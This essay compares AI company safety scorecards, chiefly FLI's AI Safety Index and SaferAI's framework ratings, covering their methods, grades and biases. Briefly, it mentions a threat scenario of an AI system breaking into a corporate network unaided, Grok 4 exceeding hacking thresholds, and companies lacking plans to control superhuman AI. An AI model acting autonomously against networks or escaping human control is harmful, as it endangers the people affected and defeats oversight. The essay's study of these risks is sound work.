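# AI company safety scorecards: grading developers without endorsing or opposing them all

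## Scorecards between backing one developer and opposing all of them

An AI company safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades or scores AI companies on their safety practices. Researchers and nonprofit groups have published several since 2023. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce global catastrophic risks. Most of the graded companies are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

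Scorecards particularly interest people who think that advanced AI may be impossible to control in time. Some of these people work, or have worked, for the developers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon urged other lab researchers to do the same. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes a reply from Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

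People with this view would generally prefer an international halt to frontier development. Governments have not agreed to one, and no individual or small organisation can bring one about. In the meantime, supporters of a halt have to decide how to treat the companies.

### Three courses of action

One option is to back the most cautious frontier developer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which explains Carlsmith's move from a grantmaker to the AI company in November 2025. Carlsmith argues that frontier developers can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test models for danger, producing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighs what the company adds to the race. To those who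 want only a halt, Carlsmith replies that many proposed halts are meant to buy time for learning how to make AI safe, and somebody has to do that learning. Still, Carlsmith is "less sure than I'd like to be" that Anthropic does more good than harm.

People can oppose all frontier development. If nobody can control a superhuman system, it matters little who builds it, and supporting any builder brings it closer. Holly Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* adds the political argument that many people hesitate to oppose an industry unless all of it is bad, so a company that presents itself as the good one makes the rest harder to regulate.

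Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Elmore is about how a careful company affects everyone else. Its rivals may copy its precautions, in which case supporting it does some good across the industry. Or legislators may take its existence as a sign that the industry can regulate itself. Neither writer offers a measurement of either effect, and both could occur at once.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, sees the whole AI safety community dividing along similar lines. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes one camp that wants to race to superintelligence safely and another that does not want to race. Tegmark associates the first camp with voluntary commitments by companies, and the second with binding standards like those that medicines must meet before sale. Two camps may be too few to cover the community's views. A reader who replied to the essay on the Effective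 Altruism Forum had polled that forum's users and received 39 votes. About a quarter wanted a pause now, a fifth wanted one if AI reached some threshold, and nearly a third wanted other regulation. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but a fair number of voters held conditional views, which require somebody to monitor what the companies are doing.

The third course is to grade every developer in public. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies, has set out the fullest argument for it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reason that once one company adopts a precaution, its rivals can no longer easily call it impractical. They expect companies to care about their reputation where it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Grades also create a baseline, so outsiders can notice when a company's practices get worse.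 Grading has a further attraction for someone who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, because a grader can press for better conduct without first deciding whether any of these companies should exist.

### What the graders look at

Much of the evidence behind the grades comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will detect and limit severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, companies from around the world agreed to publish such documents at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve by December 2025. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own.

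In a well-made framework, the company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then names a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, such as a given level of skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that must be in place once a model shows that sign. A pause commitment is a promise to stop development or release if danger passes a stated level and the company cannot get the safeguards working. For anyone worried about loss of control, this is the most important commitment, since it is the only one that requires the company to stop. It has also proved easy to rewrite. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments of this kind.

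The Future of Life Institute's index includes a grade for existential safety, which is a company's preparation for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This grade is separate from those for matters such as current harms or transparency. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, and one reviewer wrote that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping such systems under control.

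### First in the class with a C+

Suppose the best pupil in a class of eight gets a C+. Based on that grade, the pupil can truthfully report coming first, and the teacher can truthfully tell the parents that the work is not good enough.

First place is a relative rank, which shows only how a company compares with the others. "Not good enough" refers to an absolute standard, a fixed level of practice that a company meets or fails to meet whatever the others do. Either can change without the other. If every pupil in a class improves or declines by a full grade, the order stays the same, and the best pupil can be first with a D+. A weak pupil can also climb two places without improving if two others do badly enough. The order alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

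The example is realistic, since Anthropic came first in FLI's July 2026 edition with a C+. Readers have drawn different messages from the index since the first edition, whose press coverage is listed on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) page. Time's headline on 12 December 2024 emphasized the ranking, "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" A day later the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum emphasized the low grades, with "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety". FLI's own press office has tried to convey both. For the second edition, Hardin (2025), in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, used the second half of the headline to add that all the companies were still falling short.

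### The scorecards and their stated aims

The earliest of the four scorecards considered here dates from 2023. On 27 October that year, shortly before its AI Safety Summit, the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier AI safety. At its request, six leading companies released their safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues scored each policy against the government's list in a review on the website of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They gave two points for each practice a company met, one for a "maybe" and none for a failure, then converted the totals into percentages and letter grades. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, a B, and Meta scored lowest with 48%, an F.

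The reviewers' stated aim was to encourage a "race to the top" on safety, and they also called for regulation. Absolute standards can be too easy to meet if they are loosely worded. All six companies, for example, met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which led the reviewers to suspect that the government had worded it too loosely.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote that review, launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, a website that lists what AI companies should do about extreme risks and scores them on what they do. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person. When asked below the announcement what the site was for, Stein-Perlman answered that the original goal had involved getting public attention, that this had come to look unlikely, and that the launch was largely a way to get feedback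 on what the goals should be. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard but did not "feel great about the numbers" and regarded the site mostly as a collection of information, according to *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*.

In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman predicted that someone else would soon produce a scorecard better suited to public attention, with a credible organisation behind it, recognisable experts as graders, and criteria less focused on existential risk. Two nonprofits published scorecards of their own before the end of that year.

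SaferAI published the first of these scorecards on 2 October 2024, rating six companies' risk management. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), an article in Time, reported that the organisation gets most of its money from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, wanted to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, and hoped they would adopt principles from nuclear power, aviation and biosafety. He presented the ratings as a way to "fill a hole" until governments did such assessments themselves, which implies that a good regulator would make scorecards unnecessary.

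FLI followed with the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades the companies. Hardin (2024) announced the first edition in *AI Safety Index Released* on 11 December 2024. The second came out on 17 July 2025. The third came out on 2 December 2025, and Cumming (2025) announced it in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth, *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July 2026.

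*AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), FLI's report on the first edition, says that the index "aims to incentivize responsible AI development", partly by highlighting commendable efforts. In the month it was published, Tegmark told IEEE Spectrum that the aim was not to shame anybody. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, hoped that the index would encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. These statements reflect a wish for companies to compete on safety, which is a little at odds with FLI's campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence. FLI also said in 2024 that it wanted to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. People who use the index this way will probably come to trust some company more than before, most likely the one ranked highest.

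So far the top-ranked company has usually been Anthropic. It came first in the 2023 review, in SaferAI's first ratings, and in both the first and the latest editions of FLI's index. Time's article on FLI's first edition reported that Anthropic had ranked highest but received only a C, and in the same sentence counted it among "the industry's safest players". A supporter of the company can cite its first place as independent confirmation of Carlsmith's judgement. Elmore's argument implies that ranking first does damage, because it gives the public a reason to think well of one developer and so to leave the others alone. The graders are counting on the low mark to embarrass the leader and on the ranking to push the companies below it to improve.

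## How the FLI AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

FLI's Summer 2026 index (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. An indicator is a single practice or fact that FLI gathers evidence on, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, and seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in each domain. FLI averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the company's overall score.

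In its summary of the edition, the Future of Life Institute described the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". A company can resist that pressure more easily if it can show the grades are arbitrary or biased. Mistral, which came last, has already objected to the method.

### Choosing companies and indicators

To choose which companies to grade, FLI started with the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research.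 Last place in the index therefore means last among these nine prominent companies, and a developer that does no safety work gets no grade if FLI does not select it.

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition to track changes over time. It added two new ones, one on serious incidents involving a company's products and one on military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
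|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities in current models, testing by outsiders, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company's published policy identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Published strategy, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
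| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblower protection |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions for models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern a company's attitude to the wider debate as much as its openness. One records whether the company completed FLI's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A careful company might oppose that prohibition. Reviewers can give these indicators as little weight as they like, but FLI does not publish the weights they chose.

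### Gathering the evidence

FLI's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026. They used research papers, company policies, news reports, benchmark results and system cards, which describe how a company tested a model. They preferred companies' own documents, and used investigative journalism to find practices that companies had not disclosed.

On 20 April FLI also emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition.

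The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) grading method rewards disclosure as well as safety. For example, Z.ai told FLI that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published one, and it received an F for existential safety. To assess whistleblowing policies, FLI scored 29 features from 0 to 10 and gave a 0 wherever it had no information. Z.ai skipped those survey questions and averaged 0.0, though its staff may have better protection than that score suggests. FLI acknowledged that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

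The argument for giving no credit for undisclosed safeguards is that companies could otherwise improve their grades by publishing less. A company with a good unpublished policy can usually get credit for it by publishing it. But disclosure can also count against a company. FLI's evidence on serious incidents includes an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about thirty targets. Anthropic detected and disclosed the campaign itself. If a company had kept a similar case quiet, the reviewers would have seen a cleaner record.

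More seriously, FLI cannot verify what companies tell it. It has to assume that official reports are true, which it called a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had begun using the model widely internally. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use. FLI had only each company's word for this. Because of OpenAI's answer, FLI recommended that the company assess such risks earlier, so answering honestly may have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

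Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, run some of the benchmarks, and court cases and former employees supply other facts. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, close to OpenAI's 5.4, but reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Such outside evidence mostly concerns conduct that is already public, so it helps much less in judging how a company handles an unreleased model or how well it protects the model from theft. FLI did not try to grade spending on that protection, because companies rarely disclose it.

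The evidence sheets also contain some errors or gaps of FLI's own. For Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, a set of five tests, FLI listed a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini on one test and an average of 0.87. The zero is probably a missing result, because the other four scores average 0.87 and a real zero would lower the average to 0.70. FLI had no results for Meta's latest model on any of the four sets of benchmarks.

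According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

### Turning evidence into letters

FLI sent the evidence to its seven reviewers on 3 June. Five are AI researchers: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. All seven volunteered, and they graded only the domains that matched their expertise, so a domain may have had fewer than seven graders.

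Each domain has a written scale that defines the letter grades by absolute standards. For existential safety, an A requires a comprehensive, evidence-backed strategy with quantitative safeguards. A company with a basic strategy and few measurable safeguards gets a C, and one with vague or incomplete plans gets a D. A company gets an F if it has no credible strategy or increases the risk of catastrophe.

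The scales still leave a lot to judgement. Reviewers have to decide when a vague plan becomes a basic one, and FLI gave them no numerical test for this. The evidence sheets also set the companies side by side, so a reviewer who has just read a very poor entry may grade a mediocre one more generously, even on an absolute scale.

Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, which can affect a company's grade. In the governance domain, for example, Anthropic's whistleblowing policy averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google's 5.6 and OpenAI's 5.4, yet Anthropic received a B for governance, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The difference has to come from the other three indicators. An independent trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a growing share of the company's board. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company, has no public whistleblowing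 policy, and faced complaints of retaliation, which Google disputes. A reviewer who doubted that the trust would ever overrule Anthropic's management could give the company a lower grade on the same evidence.

Experts choose their own weights, so they can count one grave failure more heavily than several small successes. Alibaba had the highest average on HELM Safety, at 0.98, but received a C- for current harms. Several reviewers thought a model could score well on benchmarks and still cause serious harm in use, and one called passing the tests "basic functionality".

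The same freedom can lead to uneven treatment. For its new indicator, FLI gathered evidence on all nine companies' military links and found that xAI and Mistral were seeking defence work. Yet FLI reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. This probably did not help Anthropic, which still had the best grade in the domain, but a fixed rule would have applied the indicator to all nine companies.

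Binding rules in China cover some matters that American companies handle through voluntary promises, so FLI gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. The rules clearly helped the Chinese companies in some parts of the index. China requires labels on AI-generated text and images, so FLI recorded all three Chinese companies as having text watermarks. Among the other six companies, it found a text watermark only at Google DeepMind.

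The summaries could help the Chinese companies less in other areas, because FLI found no binding national rules in China on assessing the risks of frontier AI and no Chinese framework for protecting AI whistleblowers. FLI left reviewers to decide whether obeying a law deserves as much credit as acting voluntarily. For a person worried about losing control of AI, it matters little whether a safeguard comes from a law or a company policy, as long as it works. Reviewers' unfamiliarity with Chinese law is unlikely to explain the Chinese companies' F grades for existential safety, since China had only non-binding guidance on loss of control.

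### The Summer 2026 results

The Future of Life Institute published these scores and grades:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
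| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The text of the full report doesn't quite match this table. In one passage, FLI gave OpenAI an overall C+, perhaps carried over by mistake from the previous edition, when OpenAI did receive that grade. In another, FLI wrote that no company exceeded a C- for existential safety, which suggests that at least one company got a C-, but the best grade in the table is a D+. The figures below follow the table because in both cases its letter grades fit the numerical scores and FLI's grades for each domain.

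Existential safety is the weakest domain. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies. According to FLI, these companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. FLI counted 46 relevant research publications by Anthropic since 2023, 40 by Google DeepMind, 28 by OpenAI, nine by Meta, four by Alibaba and none by the other four companies. It also looked for quantitative safety plans, which would put an upper bound on the chance that a company's control methods fail, and found none.

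Several companies work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, hoping to spot dangerous behaviour early. One reviewer questioned whether this research would be enough even if it succeeded, because "detection is not prevention". That is a fair criticism of a company that relies on interpretability alone, but it has less force where interpretability is one of several overlapping defences, an approach Sam Bowman of Anthropic has argued for. Even then, listing the defences does not show that they would hold against a system more capable than the people who built them.

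Mistral received an F in every domain except information sharing. It told Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave, so customers can run and modify the models themselves. The company argues that this lets customers add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

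One indicator counts against open weights. It covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and FLI found no such protection in the open models of Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Two others favour openness. The privacy indicator covers whether customers can run a company's best model on their own machines, and the indicator on supporting outside research counts open weights as a form of deep access.

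Comparing Mistral with other open developers is more telling. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of their best models:

| Benchmark | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench, refusal of harmful requests (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM, trustworthiness (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) | 54.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |

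Mistral came last on all four tests among the eight companies with results. The tests leave out controls that a customer might add later, so Mistral can reasonably say that they miss part of its approach. But they leave out the same controls for DeepSeek and Z.ai, which did better. Mistral also has no published safety framework or public whistleblower policy, and it could write both without closing its models. The openness of its models may have hurt its result, but only a little.

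### Recomputing Anthropic's score

FLI converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six domain grades, in the order of the table, therefore average:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, and the gap almost certainly comes from rounding. FLI averages the reviewers' numbers before converting the result to a letter, and it appears to round down. Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) for its 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7), and xAI received an F for its 0.65, which is close to a D- (0.7). FLI did the same in its Summer 2025 edition, when 0.62 became an F and 1.23 became a D.

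If the domain letters work this way too, a C+ can stand for any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7. Anthropic's letters would then allow any average from 2.55 to just under 2.90, the figure we get by using the top of each range. Its published score of 2.66 falls inside those limits, and the other eight published scores also fall within the ranges their letters allow.

Some differences in the results are too small to mean much. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, its domain score would rise by 1/7 and its overall score by 1/42, or about 0.024, roughly its shortfall. Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. The 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's opinion.

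The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, which may help them grade candidly but prevents outsiders from seeing how much they disagreed. An average of C could come from seven Cs or from a mixture of As and Fs.

Recalculating the scores without the information-sharing domain partly tests the objection about disclosure. Anthropic would score about 2.5, OpenAI about 2.2 and Google DeepMind about 1.8. The order of the nine companies would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba might change places. The ranking therefore depends little on the domain that rewards disclosure most directly, although disclosure also affects scores in the other domains.

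### A panel that worries about catastrophe

Axios pointed out that several of the reviewers, including Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, have significant concerns about advanced AI. FLI itself campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a company could argue that FLI's panel was bound to give low marks.

FLI chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but conceded that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. People who know the subject well and have no opinion about the danger would be hard to find, and a panel of company employees would be more obviously biased.

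The concern should matter most in the existential safety domain. Without that domain, Anthropic would rise to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, OpenAI would get a C+, and Google DeepMind would stay at a C. The companies' order would again hold, apart from a possible swap between Z.ai and Alibaba. Even readers who dismiss existential risk would find no company above a B- on the other five domains.

The reviewers may have carried their concern into those domains too, and this can't be ruled out because the grades are confidential. But some of their harshest comments were about harm that has reportedly already happened, including suicides linked to chatbots and sexual images of children generated with xAI's Grok. The panel was, if anything, lenient on existential safety itself. On the written scale, an F is reserved for a company with no credible strategy, but the reviewers gave the top three companies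 a D or a D+ despite finding no explicit strategy at any of them.

### Five As and an F

FLI gives all six domains equal weight, so strength in five of them can make up for failure in the sixth. Imagine a company with an A in every domain except existential safety, where it gets an F. Its overall score would be:

(4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 4.0 + 0) / 6 = 20 / 6 = 3.33

A company can get an F in existential safety and still earn a B+ overall, which is higher than any overall grade FLI has given in four editions. On FLI's scale, that F means the company has no credible strategy for existential safety or is making a catastrophe more likely. The F keeps the company out of the A range, because even with five A+ grades its average would be 3.58, a B+, but it doesn't limit the overall grade any further.

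No real company is near this position. Anthropic's grade for existential safety is poor, which lowers its overall grade by roughly a fifth to a quarter of a point. But the example shows where a company would focus if it wanted a better grade. Raising any domain by a full letter adds one sixth of a point to the overall grade. A company can make progress in information sharing by publishing documents it already has. A credible plan for controlling superhuman AI would take far more work, and may be impossible. On its web page for the edition, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort".

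A plain average is defensible. Current harms and whistleblower protection matter in their own right, and a company should get some credit for improving its performance on them. FLI also prints the domain grades beneath the overall one, so a careful reader would notice the F. Other ways of combining the domains could prevent good marks elsewhere from offsetting it. With the present method, a reader mainly worried about losing control of AI learns more from the existential safety grade than from the overall grade.

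## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch award points, and whether the scorecards agree

FLI lets its reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. SaferAI fixes the weights beforehand and splits the assessment into much smaller pieces, so an outsider can trace a company's total back to particular sentences in its safety framework. But SaferAI covers less than FLI does, because its scorers consider only the framework.

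Stelling and colleagues score each company on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The basic idea is that a company should state how much risk it will accept, choose measurements that show when it is getting close to that limit, and have controls ready before it gets there. SaferAI published all 780 scores for the twelve companies, each with quotations from the company's framework, SaferAI's reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, in more than 100,000 words.

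SaferAI groups its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would make it act. Risk treatment covers its safeguards, including protection against theft of the model. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders. Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers most important.

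Scorers choose from seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the matter and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. One criterion is whether a senior executive is responsible for risk. Anthropic described a similar post in detail and got 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, mentioned a related role without describing it and got 25%. The median was 0%. A company also scores higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider".

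### From Meta's framework to a score

Risk modelling, which SaferAI scores under risk identification, means working out step by step how an AI model could contribute to a disaster. In its framework, Meta commits to developing threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it lists and mapping "the potential causal pathways" to that outcome. In one of its examples, an AI system breaks into a large company's network without human help, even though the company has installed every security update and requires more than a password to log in. Meta describes how the attack would unfold and which abilities a model would need for it.

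SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of the twelve companies. xAI got 31%, and the others got between 4% and 29%. Meta lost marks partly because, like every other company, it did not publish estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. In red-teaming, people attack an AI model to find its weaknesses. No company scored above 10% for using the results to improve its risk models.

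The 41% is not one of the seven levels because it averages several smaller items. It then counts towards Meta's score for risk identification, which was only 23%. That dimension also covers how a company looks for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and all twelve companies got between 0% and 10% for this. Meta's overall score is the average of its four dimensions:

(23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25, which SaferAI reports as 21%

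A reader who thinks Meta deserved a higher mark for its network scenario can find the passage, read SaferAI's reasoning and work out how much a higher mark would change the result. Readers can't do this with FLI's grades because they are confidential.

### The scores and the peer ceiling

SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The scores below are older and come from Stelling and colleagues' paper. They predate the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued in April 2026, so they are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging where those three companies stand today. OpenAI and xAI had not replaced their 2025 frameworks by June 2026.

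| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
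| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. A criterion of average weight is worth 1/65 of the total, so raising one score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points (25/65). OpenAI would have come first if the scorers had rated it that much higher on three such criteria. The gap between these two companies and the other ten is much harder to explain by small differences in scoring.

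The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring of the twelve companies on each of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues calculated it using the normal weights and got 54%, three times the median. When SaferAI's website gave Anthropic 35%, as beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* recorded, the ceiling was 53%.

The companies' good practices are spread out. Suppose a company matched the leader in each of the four dimensions: OpenAI in identification and analysis, and Anthropic in treatment and governance. It would score:

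(32 + 28 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 37.5%

That is only a few points more than Anthropic already has. To reach 54%, a company would have to copy other companies' practices one criterion at a time, sometimes from companies that rank low overall.

The ceiling helps answer a company that says it is doing all anyone could, most convincingly in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without a scientific breakthrough, and other industries did so long ago. Yet seven of the twelve companies got 0% for internal audit. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest the practices needed there may still be under development. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

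The ceiling is weaker evidence that one company could adopt every practice at once. Each practice has been feasible for at least one company, but a small developer might not be able to afford all of them. The ceiling also tends to overstate what companies have achieved, because overly generous scores are more likely to be the maximum, and adding more companies can only raise the ceiling or leave it unchanged.

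The ceiling doesn't show whether a practice is feasible if no company has adopted it, which is largely the case for protection against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies described open research questions instead of the safeguards the criteria required.

### Marks for promises

The main limit of SaferAI's ratings is that they assess written commitments rather than conduct. A company can lose marks if it takes precautions without publishing them, or gain marks for promises it does not keep. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of the second problem. Its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. A draft of the framework also included specific danger thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded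 them in tests of its hacking abilities.

They reply that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly. If a framework gets a low score, a reader who takes it at face value should conclude that the company manages risk inadequately. They accept that outsiders cannot tell a careful but secretive company from a careless one without independent audits. This is a good answer for regulators, who increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account, but it is less useful to someone trying to decide which company is actually safer.

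Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta the previous October, and it objected that the new ratings did not take all its safety work into account.

Semafor described the two rounds as the same analysis, but SaferAI had changed its method between them. The 2024 round covered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards. It also used a different scale, on which a grade above 4 out of 5 counted as strong, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. The 2025 round covered only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues thought this was fairer, because large companies publish more papers, and a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so the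 new rules may have hurt its score more than Meta's. Some of Meta's rise could therefore come from the change of method rather than from better conduct.

SaferAI also checks mostly whether a company has a process, not how good the process is. A company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring an outside auditor who knows little about AI. In practice, the scorers can't avoid judging quality altogether. Cohere said it left out the risk of AI acting autonomously because research on this risk is immature, but it got no more than 10% for justifying what it left out. A scorer who found that reason persuasive would presumably have given Cohere a higher score.

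SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its ratings, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses this, but a company placed below G42 could fairly ask for another scorer. SaferAI rates only companies that have published a framework. Mistral and Z.ai got no score because they had not published the frameworks they promised at the Seoul summit, while Cohere, which had published one, came last. FLI's index, by contrast, gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks.

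### One person's percentages

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch without a panel or staff. He decides which actions companies should take against extreme risks, groups the actions into weighted categories, and gives each company a percentage for each action. A company's overall score is a weighted average. Readers can click on a company, a category or a single cell to see the evidence behind the scores.

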